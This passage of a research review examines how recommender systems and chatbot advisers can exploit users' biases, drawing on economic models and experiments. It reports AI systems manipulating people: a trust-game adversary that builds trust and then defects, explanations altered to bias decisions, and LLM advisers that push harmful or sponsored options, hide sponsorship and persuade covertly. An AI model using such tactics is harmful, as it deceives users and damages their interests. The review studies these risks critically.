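Each day the system picks one of 1,000 new videos to show a user. It earns 1 if she watches to the end and 0 if she doesn't. Five numbers between 0 and 1 describe what the video offers, such as its genre, story and characters. Five more describe its tricks, such as cliff-hangers. The user has ten matching numbers, five for what she enjoys and five for the tricks that work on her.

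Let Δ_R be the distance between the user and the video on the preference numbers, and Δ_p the distance on the bias numbers. She finishes the video with probability

exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²).

Watching the video is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to her, where 0 is the value of whatever she would have done instead. Tricks don't appear in this second formula, so they can keep her watching without making it worth her time. She gains only if Δ_R² is below 0.1.

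Gorman and Armstrong averaged their results over 150 users. A fully informed system, which knows all ten of the user's numbers, picks the video she is most likely to finish, and she finishes it about 77% of the time. An aligned system always picks the video that best fits her preferences, and she finishes it about 46% of the time. Her average reward is about −2.4 with the fully informed system and about +3 with the aligned one.

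Three invented videos show how the formulas produce figures like these. The last column is the product of the previous two, on the assumption that she gains or loses only from videos she finishes. This assumption fits the published results.

| Video | Δ_R² | Δ_p² | Chance she finishes | Worth to her if she does | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fits her tastes | 0.04 | 0.74 | 46% | 6 | 2.8 |
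| B: fits both moderately well | 0.13 | 0.13 | 77% | −3 | −2.3 |
| C: fits her biases | 0.74 | 0.04 | 46% | −64 | −29 |

The aligned system picks A and the fully informed system picks B. B suits her fairly well and its tricks are fairly effective on her, and the combination makes it the hardest of the three videos for her to switch off.

She is equally likely to finish A and C, because the first formula treats the two distances alike. Her preferences are therefore exactly as useful to know as her biases for a system that only wants her to finish videos. In the simulation, too, a system that started with knowledge of preferences did as well as one that started with knowledge of biases. But the user fares very differently, because a system that looked only at her preferences would pick A, while one that looked only at her biases would pick C.

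That difference comes from the assumption that tricks add nothing to her enjoyment. This is a reasonable way to define a trick, but it means the simulation illustrates the claim about biases more than it tests that claim.

The difference also shrinks with time, because these systems learn from what the user watches. Each generates a thousand random users, gives more weight to those likely to have watched the same videos as she did, and uses the weighted average to predict what she will finish next. Her reward falls as a system that starts out knowing her preferences learns which tricks work on her, and rises as one that starts out knowing her biases learns her tastes. In both cases it gradually approaches −2.4, her reward under the fully informed system.

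Even at the start, the system given her preferences leaves her slightly worse off than if she had watched nothing, presumably because it already favours videos whose tricks work on most people. Gorman and Armstrong's claim therefore holds for a system that has just started or that can't learn. If the system keeps learning, the lasting harm comes from its goal of getting videos finished, whatever information it started with. Their proposal to teach systems people's preferences but not their biases would have to address that harm.

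A system that makes better use of its data reaches that point sooner. In one variation, the system learned one of the user's ten numbers each time she rejected a video. This represents a system that can interpret its records, for example by detecting that people tend to stop a video at the part they like least. At first it did no better than a system with none of the numbers, but it soon overtook the systems that had started with half of them.

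Information about biases can also help the user. The aligned system ignores how likely she is to finish a video, so it wastes many days on good videos that she abandons. Suppose a fourth video has a Δ_R² of 0.05 and a Δ_p² of 0.30. It is worth 5 to her and she finishes it 70% of the time, so its average value is 3.5, which is higher than A's. A system working for her would need information about her biases to calculate this.

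Whether the fully informed system leaves her worse off than having no videos depends on numbers that Gorman and Armstrong chose. If her alternatives were worth 5 less, B would be worth 2 to her, though A would still be the better choice. By a rough calculation, the fully informed system would do her no harm on average if it had a few thousand videos to pick from, because a larger catalogue more often contains a video that fits both her tastes and her biases.

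Gorman and Armstrong cite a field experiment by Zhao and colleagues as a real case of the same problem. Some users clicked more because they couldn't find what they were looking for. A recommender that maximised clicks would give them more of that experience, and the extra clicks would count as success.

### Steering by values and steering by mistakes

*Steering Fallible Consumers* (Heidhues, Köster and Kőszegi, 2023) analyses a case closer to Maya's. An intermediary recommends one product and earns a fixed commission if the consumer buys it. The consumer judges the product by v + m, where v is its true value to her and m is her mistake about that value, and she doesn't ask why the intermediary chose it.

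Suppose the climbing school offers many courses. Half are worth 2 more to Maya than staying at home, and the other half 2 less. Half of the courses in each group carry the label, which makes her overestimate a course by 3. She books any course that seems better than staying at home, so she turns down only the bad courses that lack the label. The table shows how the outcome depends on what the adviser knows about her.

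| What the adviser knows | What it recommends | Chance she books | Average worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any course | 75% | 0.5 |
| Her values (v) | A good course | 100% | 2 |
| Her mistakes (m) | A labelled course | 100% | 0 |
| Whether she would book | Anything but a bad course without a label | 100% | 0.67 |

The adviser sells every time with any of the three kinds of knowledge, so its commission gives it no reason to prefer one over another. Maya does best if the adviser knows her values. If it knows only her mistakes, it sells more than it would by recommending at random, but the courses are no better on average. The extra bookings are for courses she would have been right to refuse.

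Heidhues and colleagues show that this pattern is general. When the intermediary has good enough information to make a purchase very likely, steering by values helps every consumer, while steering by mistakes harms everyone whose refusals are right on average. People who refuse too often are the exception. For example, if Maya's fear of heights made her turn down courses she would love, an adviser that pushed her into booking more often might do her good.

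The last row of the table describes an adviser with a response model. Heidhues and colleagues call this approach steering by perceived value and find that it helps people who would gain from random recommendations, such as Maya. This works because the adviser is choosing among courses, and the ones Maya would book are better on average than the ones she wouldn't.

When an adviser instead chooses among messages about a single course, the message doesn't change the course's value, v, so any extra bookings must come from a change in m. Heidhues and colleagues therefore classify experiments on how to market a given product as steering by mistakes. A message can still help if it corrects an underestimate, for instance by telling Maya that beginners stay close to the ground. But the adviser can't tell from its sales figures whether it has corrected a mistake or created one.

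The harm grows if the seller can also adjust the price. Maya overvalues a labelled course by 3, so a seller who charged the most she would pay would leave her 3 worse off, whether the course was good or bad. If she were rational, a seller could at most take her whole gain, but her mistakes remove that limit.

These results depend on Maya not thinking about the adviser's motives. If she realised that it always recommended labelled courses, she could subtract 3 from her first impression and book only the good ones. She would then gain 1 on average, twice as much as from random recommendations.

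Heidhues and colleagues argue that harmful steering is probably common, since companies now have many products to choose from and plenty of data on each customer. They also think that people buy too much because firms often hide parts of the price. Both conclusions are tentative and rest on suggestive evidence. They think steering is more likely to be beneficial when it relies only on interests people have declared themselves, or on a search they started for a narrow type of product.

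### Illusions that fade and illusions that last

In that model, Maya buys once and never finds out how wrong she was. Real customers often find out and stop buying. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) studies a platform whose customer learns from experience. Some products have *glossiness*, the paper's term for features that make a product look better than it is for a while. Their working paper, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), sets out the model in detail.

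Suppose the platform recommends climbing gyms to Maya and sets the monthly fee. A good gym is worth £100 a month to her and a poor one is worth nothing. Of every hundred gyms, fifty are good, twenty-five are plainly poor and twenty-five are poor but glossy, perhaps because parties for new members distract from the broken equipment. Maya takes a month on average to notice that a plainly poor gym is poor, but she can't notice that a glossy one is poor until the gloss wears off.

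Maya knows these proportions and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. The platform charges the most she is willing to pay, which is £100 times the probability she assigns to the gym being good. That is £50 at first, and it rises as time passes without bad news. If gloss never wore off, she would pay £59 after one good month and £66 after three. The price would never exceed £67, because a gym that still looks good may be glossy.

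If the platform knows no more than Maya does, she breaks even on average, because she pays exactly what she expects to get and her expectations are right on average. But the platform may instead learn from similar customers which gyms are glossy, without Maya realising that it knows. The model includes no other error in her reasoning.

A glossy gym costs her £50 in the first month and gives her nothing. Two in three of the other gyms are good, so the same £50 spent at one of them gets her £67 of value on average. The platform's data will therefore help or harm her depending on which gym it recommends.

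The fee depends only on what she believes, so it follows the same path at either gym until she gets bad news. The platform therefore prefers the gym where bad news is less likely to interrupt the payments. If gloss lasts for years, she will keep paying for years at a glossy gym, whereas one in three of the others will soon disappoint her, so the platform recommends the glossy gym. If gloss lasts only a day, she is certain to see through a glossy gym before long but would stay for good at two in three of the others, so the platform steers her away from gloss, which benefits her.

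Acemoglu and colleagues prove that better data raises both the platform's profit and the user's welfare when gloss fades fast enough. They also prove that when gloss fades slowly enough, the platform still gains from better data, but the user loses more than the platform gains.

On this account, Maya's adviser has limited room to mislead her about a Saturday on the climbing wall, because she will know by the evening whether she enjoyed it. Advice about a pension or a degree is more dangerous, because the person who follows it may not find out for years that it was bad.

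More choice can make the problem worse. The chance that at least one gym is glossy is 25% if the platform has one gym to offer, 76% if it has five and 94% if it has ten. The platform needs only one glossy gym that Maya rates about as highly as the rest. The proof covers cases where gloss lasts, the platform already has enough products, and the user's initial beliefs about them are similar.

In the video simulation, by contrast, a larger catalogue helps the user, because a video's tricks have nothing to do with its quality and the system can often find one that is both gripping and good. In the glossiness model, only poor products are glossy. Which model is closer to real markets depends on whether sellers of poor products work harder to make them attractive. Heidhues and colleagues mention one reason to think they do, a finding by Murooka that deceptive products often pay higher commissions.

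Acemoglu and colleagues say that their results hold even if the platform makes some errors in detecting gloss, or if it also knows each product's true quality. But the results depend on the user drawing no conclusions from the recommendations themselves. If Maya suspected manipulation whenever the platform recommended a gym other than the one she already rated highest, the platform could not use what it knew about gloss.

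The paper leaves open whether people will learn to be this suspicious and what effect competition between platforms would have. Its model is also not based on data, and the paper calls for research on how much of this manipulation happens.

### A machine that learned to steer choices

A system can only exploit errors it has found. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) tested whether a machine could discover people's weaknesses from records of their choices, without a list of known biases.

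The researchers began with data from people doing a simple task under ordinary conditions, and trained a small neural network to predict each person's next choice. They then trained a second system, the adversary, against this network, because training it on real people would have taken far too many games. The adversary earned a reward whenever the network did what the researchers wanted. Finally, they tested the trained adversary on new volunteers in three different tasks.

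In the first task, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen, winning a cent whenever the square they chose paid out. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay, aiming to make people prefer one of them, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 payouts to each square, so it couldn't favour the target by giving it more. People still chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal payouts.

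In simulated games, the adversary first let the target pay several times, until the player settled on it. It then assigned payouts to the other square on turns when the player was unlikely to choose it, so that the player never saw them. When a player did try the other square, the adversary briefly made the target pay more often. If a player tended to switch back after one failed try, the adversary put the other square's next payout on the turn right after that try.

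The second task tested self-control. Over 350 turns, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and not press it when they saw a rare one, which appeared on 10% of turns. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. People made an average of 11.7 errors when the adversary chose the order and 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the rare shapes near the end, when people's concentration slips, but spread them out enough that people didn't become alert again.

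Dezfouli and colleagues trained the adversary in this task on a model of 770 people. It then raised errors by about a quarter without receiving any information about the new person doing the task.

The third task was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units and could hand any part of them to the adversary, which received three times that amount and decided how much to give back. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible gave back a lot in the early rounds, especially to people who had risked little. Once people trusted it, it cut its repayments sharply, and in the last round it returned nothing. It earned significantly more from 209 people than a trustee that repaid at random.

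Another version, trained to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible, narrowed the gap significantly with 155 other people. It too built trust with generous early repayments, but then used that trust to reach an even split. The same method and kind of data therefore worked for both aims.

Of the three tasks, the trust game comes closest to exploitation, since the adversary's extra earnings came out of money that people had entrusted to it. The 70% figure is harder to interpret, because choosing the square that has been paying is sensible and the figure doesn't show that anyone earned less as a result. A standard learning algorithm with none of the usual human biases chose the target 73% of the time when facing an adversary trained against it. So the adversary may have exploited the fact that any learner sees only the results of its own choices, rather than a flaw in how people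 think.

The adversaries did poorly against opponents they had not trained for. The one trained on human data got the learning algorithm to choose the target only 55.2% of the time, and the one trained on the algorithm got the network that imitated people to choose it 58.1% of the time. So a system would need a good model of people in particular to steer them.

Even the adversary trained on human data did better against its model of people (76.4%) than against real people (70%). Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the volunteers may have differed from the people in the training data. They also warn, more generally, that an adversary pushes people into situations that are missing from ordinary records, and that predictions are least reliable in those situations.

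Later work on the first task suggests that formal models are worth using. In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, Loewenstein, Dan and Plonsky held a competition to design the payouts that would most bias people's choices. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* reports that designs based on mathematical models influenced people more than designs based on psychological intuition.

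These systems controlled the rewards people received or the shapes they saw, but none gave advice. An adviser has no such control over Maya's weekends, so it can't arrange for her first three climbing sessions to go well, or for the walk to disappoint her whenever she tries it.

### Changing the reasons behind a recommendation

An adviser controls the reasons it gives. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) tested how far a system could steer people by changing these reasons but not its recommendation.

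Participants judged one of four things with help from an AI: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was biased, or whether a text was toxic. The AI gave its own answer and scored how much each fact had counted for or against that answer. If an AI explained its recommendation of the climbing course to Maya in this way, it might score exercise +4, the price +1 and the journey −2.

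Li and Yin first recorded the decisions of 272 people on 15 cases each. They trained a small network to predict a decision from the case, the AI's answer and the explanation. It was right between 65% and 79% of the time, depending on the task. For each new case, they chose a target decision and searched for the explanation scores that made this decision most likely according to the network. The scores had to add up in favour of the AI's real answer, but they didn't have to reflect how the AI had reached it.

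In one experiment, researchers tried to make people's decisions less fair. They set the targets so that men would appear to be high earners and women low earners, and black defendants would appear likely to reoffend and white defendants unlikely to. To measure the effect, they compared how often people made a given kind of mistake about each group.

Li and Yin report that people who saw altered explanations made significantly less fair decisions about income, reoffending and biased texts than people who saw ordinary explanations. The evidence for toxic texts was weaker. In each of the first three tasks, the effect was significant on only one of the two measures of fairness, so the explanations did not affect every kind of mistake.

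In another experiment, they used the same method to help people make more accurate decisions. This time, they altered the explanations to steer people towards the decision that best combined the AI's answer with the one a person would have reached alone, which was generally more accurate than either. The altered explanations significantly improved people's accuracy in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, judging toxic texts, people were already right more than 80% of the time.

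Participants rated the altered explanations about as highly as the ordinary ones for transparency, usefulness and trust, whether the alterations had a good or bad aim. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice the manipulation. That is likely, but the ratings are indirect evidence, because people may doubt an explanation and still give it an average score. Also, nobody had told the participants that some explanations might be false.

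This is closer to advice than the games are. The network behind it had no information about individual participants and no estimate of what they valued. A rough response model, fitted to fewer than a hundred people per task, was enough to move decisions in a chosen direction. If that holds for recommendations like Maya's, an adviser could profit from altering its explanations long before it could predict her as an individual.

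But the study doesn't show that people would accept advice against their own interests. The unfair decisions mainly wronged the people in the case files, and the participants had little stake in them. Maya knows more about her own weekends than the participants knew about a stranger's income, so a misleading score might sway her less. The explanations were also fixed sets of scores, whereas a chatbot steering someone in conversation can answer their objections.

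The helpful explanations were as fabricated as the harmful ones, because Li and Yin chose the scores for their effect on the reader. An adviser that used this method to get Maya to go on the walk would give her false reasons for a good decision. Her Saturday would be better, but she would misunderstand why, and she couldn't use the explanation to check the next recommendation.

*From Text to Trust* (2025) studies written arguments instead of scores. A language model writes several analyses of a case, and a system uses a model of human behaviour to choose which to show and when. The aim is again to lead people to the decision that best combines human and machine judgement. People shown the selected analyses made more accurate decisions and were less likely to rely on the AI when they should not.

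This kind of selection doesn't require false statements. Maya's adviser could have a language model write ten accurate paragraphs about the climbing course, then show her the three most likely to get her to book. This is the true but selective advice described in the first section, now selected by a machine. The researchers tested only helpful targets, but they call the technique a double-edged sword because it influences people so easily. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues the effort to fit explanations to their readers.

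*From Text to Trust* also stresses that the method worked because the researchers had an accurate model of human behaviour, which they built from records of people working with an AI. For the same reason, Li and Yin call for better protection of such records. Maya's adviser produces these records in normal use, since each recommendation adds an example of the reasons it gave and what she then decided.

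## What experiments with current AI advisers show

A chatbot can respond to a person's objections, which Li and Yin's fixed explanations could not do. If Maya objects that the climbing hall is too far away, a chatbot can tell her how other customers use the time on the train. Several research groups have had chatbots with something to sell, or a hidden aim, talk to people and recorded what they chose.

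### An adviser with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to make decisions for an imaginary user, with help from a chatbot. One group chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. The other group decided how to handle low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

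Each situation came with four options, one designed to be the best and three to be harmful. Among the products, one harmful option looked like an online scam, one cost more than the user's budget for features she didn't need, and one was cheap at first but had subscription fees that would later exceed her budget. The harmful ways of handling emotional problems were withdrawing, venting and self-blame. Participants rated all four options, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns and then rated the options again.

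All the chatbots ran on the language model GPT-4o. The neutral one had instructions to help the user. The second had a hidden target among the harmful options, and under its instructions, it would earn 100 points if the person chose the target, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best option. The third had the same aim plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

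| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Products: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotions: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotions: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

Cohen's h is a standard measure of the gap between two percentages, and by convention 0.5 is a medium gap and 0.8 a large one. For switches to a harmful option, the gap between the hidden aim and the neutral chatbot was 0.68 in both groups. With the added tactics it was 0.64 for products and 0.67 for emotions. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral chatbot and 62.3% for the hidden aim in the product group, but the effect sizes fit the figures in the table.)

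So the list of tactics produced no additional switches, probably because GPT-4o had already learned how salespeople and manipulators talk from its training text. A climbing school wouldn't need to hire a psychologist to make its adviser manipulative, and a rule against putting such tactics into a chatbot's instructions would do very little to protect Maya.

The simple version's instructions also told the chatbot to reason about the person's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before each reply. The experiment therefore shows that a model already told to manipulate people needs no list of tactics, but leaves open whether a commission alone would make it manipulate them. With only about forty people for each chatbot in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from the tactics. The ratings for products may reflect such a benefit, since the target gained more with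 the tactics than without (0.68 against 0.48 standard deviations, compared with the neutral chatbot). For emotional problems, it gained less with the tactics than without (0.34 against 0.56).

Few participants seem to have noticed the chatbot's hidden aim. Nobody asked them directly, but in the product group, signs of an ulterior motive were mentioned by none of those with the neutral chatbot, 13.2% of those whose chatbot had the simple aim, and 28.9% of those whose chatbot also used the added tactics. In the emotional group, the figures were 2.5%, 8.1% and 9.7%, in the same order. For products, the added tactics made people more suspicious of the chatbot but did not make it more effective.

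The participants themselves lost nothing, because the user and her money were imaginary. Sabour and colleagues wrote certain options to be harmful, so neither they nor the chatbots had to find out what a person values. All three chatbots, including the neutral one, received the participant's scores on a ten-question personality test, so the experiment can't show whether that information made any difference.

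Personal data may matter more for choosing whom to target. People with lower self-esteem switched to harmful products somewhat more often (p = 0.03). Sabour and colleagues tested many characteristics, so this link may be due to chance. But a seller that relied on it could reserve its most aggressive selling for people whose messages suggested low self-esteem.

### What models do for a sponsor

A sponsor's commission is closer to Maya's case than a points scheme. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models as flight-booking assistants. The instructions encouraged but didn't require the assistant to favour airlines whose tickets earned the booking company a commission. A simulated customer then asked for a recommendation, and the assistant had to choose between a cheaper flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price.

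Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. These models are about a year old, and their results differ so much that we can't assume a newer model would behave like any of them.

The customer's message also contained clues to income, such as occupation. On average, models recommended the more expensive flight 64.1% of the time to customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of the time to those who seemed poor. Gemini 3 Pro recommended it to 74% of the well-off customers. For the poor customers, the paper reports 27% in its introduction and 0% in its results. The gap between the two groups widened when models reasoned at length before answering.

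The models inferred each customer's income, though not what she enjoys, and changed their advice to her accordingly. It is harder to tell why. The extra cost hurts a rich customer less, so the same pattern could come from a considerate adviser trying to balance the customer's interests against the company's, or from a shop that charges each customer as much as she will pay.

To separate these motives, Wu and colleagues varied the commission and the customer's wealth, and fitted an equation to the recommendations. It sets the log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight equal to

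α + β(c₀ − c₁)/w + γrc₁,

where c₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, c₀ the price of the cheaper one, w the customer's wealth and r the commission rate. The number α is the model's general readiness to recommend the sponsor. The number β measures how far it takes the customer's loss into account, and γ how far it responds to the company's commission.

Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but few responded consistently to the commission. An adviser that maximised its expected earnings, like the one in the section on rational listeners, would generally push the sponsor harder as the commission rose from 1% to 20%. These models followed a suggestion to favour sponsors, but favoured them less when the customer had little money, and didn't seem to calculate what the company would earn. Some recommended the sponsor so often that a higher commission could have little visible effect.

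The moderation was limited, since models still recommended the more expensive ticket 21.4% of the time when the customer could afford only the cheaper one. When she could afford neither, the rate rose to 31.5%, although buying the more expensive ticket would leave her further in debt. Concern for her welfare doesn't explain this rise, which makes more sense if the models had avoided the more expensive ticket in the first case partly because she couldn't have paid for it.

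Ryan Liu, one of the researchers, told The Indian Express that the last thing he wants is for everyone to pretend to be poor to get better deals. A rational Maya would pretend to be poor, for the same reason she would overstate her threshold if the adviser asked for it.

In a second test, the customer asked to book a specific unsponsored flight. Every model brought up a sponsored alternative at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, journey times or stopovers. But on average, the models that mentioned the sponsored flight failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time and left out that flight's price 21% of the time, though nobody had told them what to leave out. This is the true but selective advice described in the first section.

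Telling a model whose interests to serve helped in many cases but not all. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to act only in the customer's interest.

Some sponsors sell products that are bad for nearly anyone who needs them. When a simulated user in financial trouble asked for help, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored payday lender in 71% of trials, and Liu told Yashee that all but one of the models did so more than 60% of the time. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports a similar follow-up test in which ten openly available models promoted a predatory product to a user in distress in 958 of 1,000 runs.

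That paper also tested a defence. For ordinary products, adding a thirty-token request to the user's message cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in the open models, and to zero in each OpenAI model tested. A model that favours the sponsor by default can evidently still give a fair answer when asked in the right way. But the user has to know what to request, and *Just Ask for a Table* predicts that the request would do little for someone in financial distress, who is in no position to compare offers.

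### What people do with sponsored advice

Those tests had no human customers, so they can't show whether people would follow the advice or see through it. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot for about half an hour to write stories, plan meals and draft letters. One group saw no adverts. For the others, the chatbot inferred each person's demographics, interests and personality from their messages and worked products into its answers. Half of these people saw a small "Sponsored" link beneath any answer that contained an advert.

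Most people in the groups with adverts noticed product names, but fewer realised that these were advertising. Even when the adverts were labelled, 49.15% of people noticed none. People rated the chatbot with unlabelled adverts as more credible and more helpful than the one without adverts, while those who saw the label found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. A company that measured only user satisfaction would therefore have a reason to leave the label off.

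Participants didn't buy anything, so the study shows deception more clearly than harm. It also had no group that saw untargeted adverts, and the chatbot chose each product at random from ten that matched the topic of conversation. The profile may have made the adverts sound more natural, but participants might have missed them even without it.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested something closer to a real purchase. The researchers asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 and told them they would receive it. Some participants used an ordinary search page. Others talked to a chatbot that searched the catalogue for them and showed five books at a time. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models from late 2025. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the results as sponsored.

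The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book and how well they detected the promotion. The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were sponsored. People who reported no bias scored zero.

| How the system treated sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
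| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Switching from a search page to a chatbot did not alone significantly change how often people chose sponsored books, but instructing the chatbot to persuade them raised the share by about 34 percentage points. The five models were about equally effective.

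The warning and labels didn't significantly reduce that effect. Many people knew about the sponsorship but, unlike the rational listener, didn't discount the praise enough. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with the chatbot's arguments. If so, Maya might read that the climbing school is a sponsor and still take "this course is perfect for someone who likes a challenge" as an honest opinion.

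Users chose sponsored books more often with the openly persuasive chatbot than with the neutral one. When the chatbot concealed its aim, this increase was about 60% smaller, mostly because it praised sponsored books less and described the others more fully. A self-interested adviser therefore faces a trade-off between influencing people and escaping notice, at least with these models. But the covert version still led users to choose sponsored books much more often than the neutral chatbot did, and fewer than one user in six reported noticing any bias.

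It is less clear that the readers lost anything. After choosing, they could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, depending on the group, and the differences were not significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had convinced people, rather than just pushing them into choices they didn't care about.

That test is coarse, however. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet most people preferred the dollar, and for them the test can't distinguish a book they value at 90 cents from one they value at nothing. People also chose before reading the book and soon after the chatbot had praised it. If the chatbot had made them overvalue their books, as in Heidhues and colleagues' model, the share of satisfied buyers could stay the same even if the books suited them less.

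When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups and by 1.2 in the search group. Some people may have given up their book to correct a mistake, and others because they resented being tricked.

The design also kept any loss to the reader small. Every book on display matched her request, and books were sponsored at random, so a sponsored book was on average as good for her as the others. Maya's loss is larger because the commission comes from a course worth 3 less to her than the walk. The experiment shows that a chatbot can redirect a choice between options of similar quality, but not that it could get people to accept a clearly worse option that they can judge for themselves.

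### How much personal information adds

These experiments compare an adviser that promotes a particular choice with one that doesn't. To measure what inference about the individual adds, researchers need two advisers with the same aim, only one of which has information about the person. Suppose Maya would book the course 20% of the time after neutral advice, 50% after a standard sales pitch and 54% after a pitch tailored to her. The standard pitch would then account for 30 percentage points of the increase, and the information about her for 4.

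The book experiment offers indirect evidence. The chatbots had no profiles of the readers, but they used what readers told them about their tastes. They appealed to those tastes 65 percentage points more often when describing sponsored books than when describing other books. Conversations with more of this personalisation were an estimated 11.8 points more likely to end with the reader choosing a sponsored book.

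Two other tactics were more strongly linked to success: raising doubts about the other books (20.9 points) and describing them flatly and briefly (18.9 points). Neither requires any knowledge of the reader. To sell the course this way, Maya's adviser would write a lively paragraph about climbing and add that a walk is also possible if the weather holds. These are correlations, since the models chose their own tactics, and a reader who was easy to persuade may have given the model more chances to use them.

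*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison directly, though with advisers that weren't selling anything. For five days in a row, 992 people talked to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version had no memory of previous days. A second received a summary of the person's earlier conversations. A third received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's life, hobbies and psychological traits.

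How competent and useful people found the model, and how close they felt to it, depended more on how long they had been using it than on whether it was personalised. Personalisation did affect their attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information, and its effects differed depending on whether it used memory or questionnaires. So an adviser may not need a detailed profile of Maya to win her trust if she comes back to it every weekend.

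The researchers didn't try to exploit anyone, and after a trial run they changed the instructions to stop the models from heightening people's emotions. They measured things that a self-serving adviser could use, such as closeness and openness to advice, but didn't test whether such an adviser would gain more from people. They designed the study to detect differences of at least 0.3 standard deviations between groups, so it could easily have missed smaller ones.

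Akbulut and colleagues report that earlier experiments produced conflicting results on how much personalisation helps persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that, in conversations about political issues, fitting arguments to a person's demographic details or initial opinion had only a small effect compared with changing the model's size, its training or the rhetorical strategy in its instructions. This held whether they personalised the model through instructions or additional training.

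Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write advertisements, political appeals and health messages tailored to people's personality traits or political leanings. The tailored messages were significantly more influential than untailored ones, both in how persuasive people found them and in behavioural outcomes such as willingness to pay or donate.

The results may disagree because even a "generic" chatbot, which has no profile of the user, can adapt to what the user says. If Maya tells it that she doesn't want to spend Saturday alone, it can promise her a friendly group. Adding a profile to a conversation therefore tests only what the profile contributes beyond what the person says. A written advertisement can't adapt in this way, so a profile has more to add. This is consistent with the larger effect in Matz and colleagues' study, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

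The kind of data matters too, and a simple calculation shows how much. Suppose half of the climbing school's customers respond best to a message about company and half to one about adventure. A customer books with probability 0.6 if she gets the message that suits her and 0.4 if she gets the other. An adviser that guesses her type correctly with probability q will sell with probability

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.

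With no information, q is 0.5 and the adviser makes a sale half the time. If demographic details raise q to 0.6, sales rise only to 52%, while perfect knowledge would raise them to 60%. Peng and colleagues' digital twins showed that demographic details, and even 500 survey answers, reveal little about how a person will react to something new. We should therefore expect only a small benefit from personalisation with data of that quality, and such a result is little evidence of what a much better model of the person could achieve.

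A benefit of that size is also hard to detect, because a trial would need nearly ten thousand people in each group to distinguish 52% from 50% reliably. That is far more than any study described here had, except perhaps the largest on political persuasion. But for a company with a million customers, the same benefit would mean 20,000 extra bookings.

Experiments also differ in the response they try to influence. Someone may have held an opinion on immigration for years, and an argument that works well on one voter often works well on others. Tastes in books and hobbies probably vary more from person to person, so personalisation can help more. Getting people to say that a message is persuasive is easier still, because saying so doesn't commit them to anything.

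A ten-minute experiment gives a system little time to learn which messages work on a particular person, whereas Maya's adviser has two years of her responses. *Tailored to you* recorded five days of conversation, which is longer than most experiments but still short, and its models weren't learning how to sell.

Most of these studies also tailor the message to the person without changing what is promoted. A real adviser can choose both. Salvi and colleagues picked sponsored books at random, and they expect that an advertiser who matched products to readers would do better. Heidhues and colleagues' argument implies that such an advertiser might also harm readers less than one that could vary only its message.

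### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

Advice can also mislead people who have nothing personal at stake and whom the system knows nothing about. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. A language model wrote each explanation to a formula that specified the type of reasoning, the evidence, the tone and the layout. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on.

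In about 65% of cases, participants based their trust in an answer mainly on the explanation. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. When participants relied on their own knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

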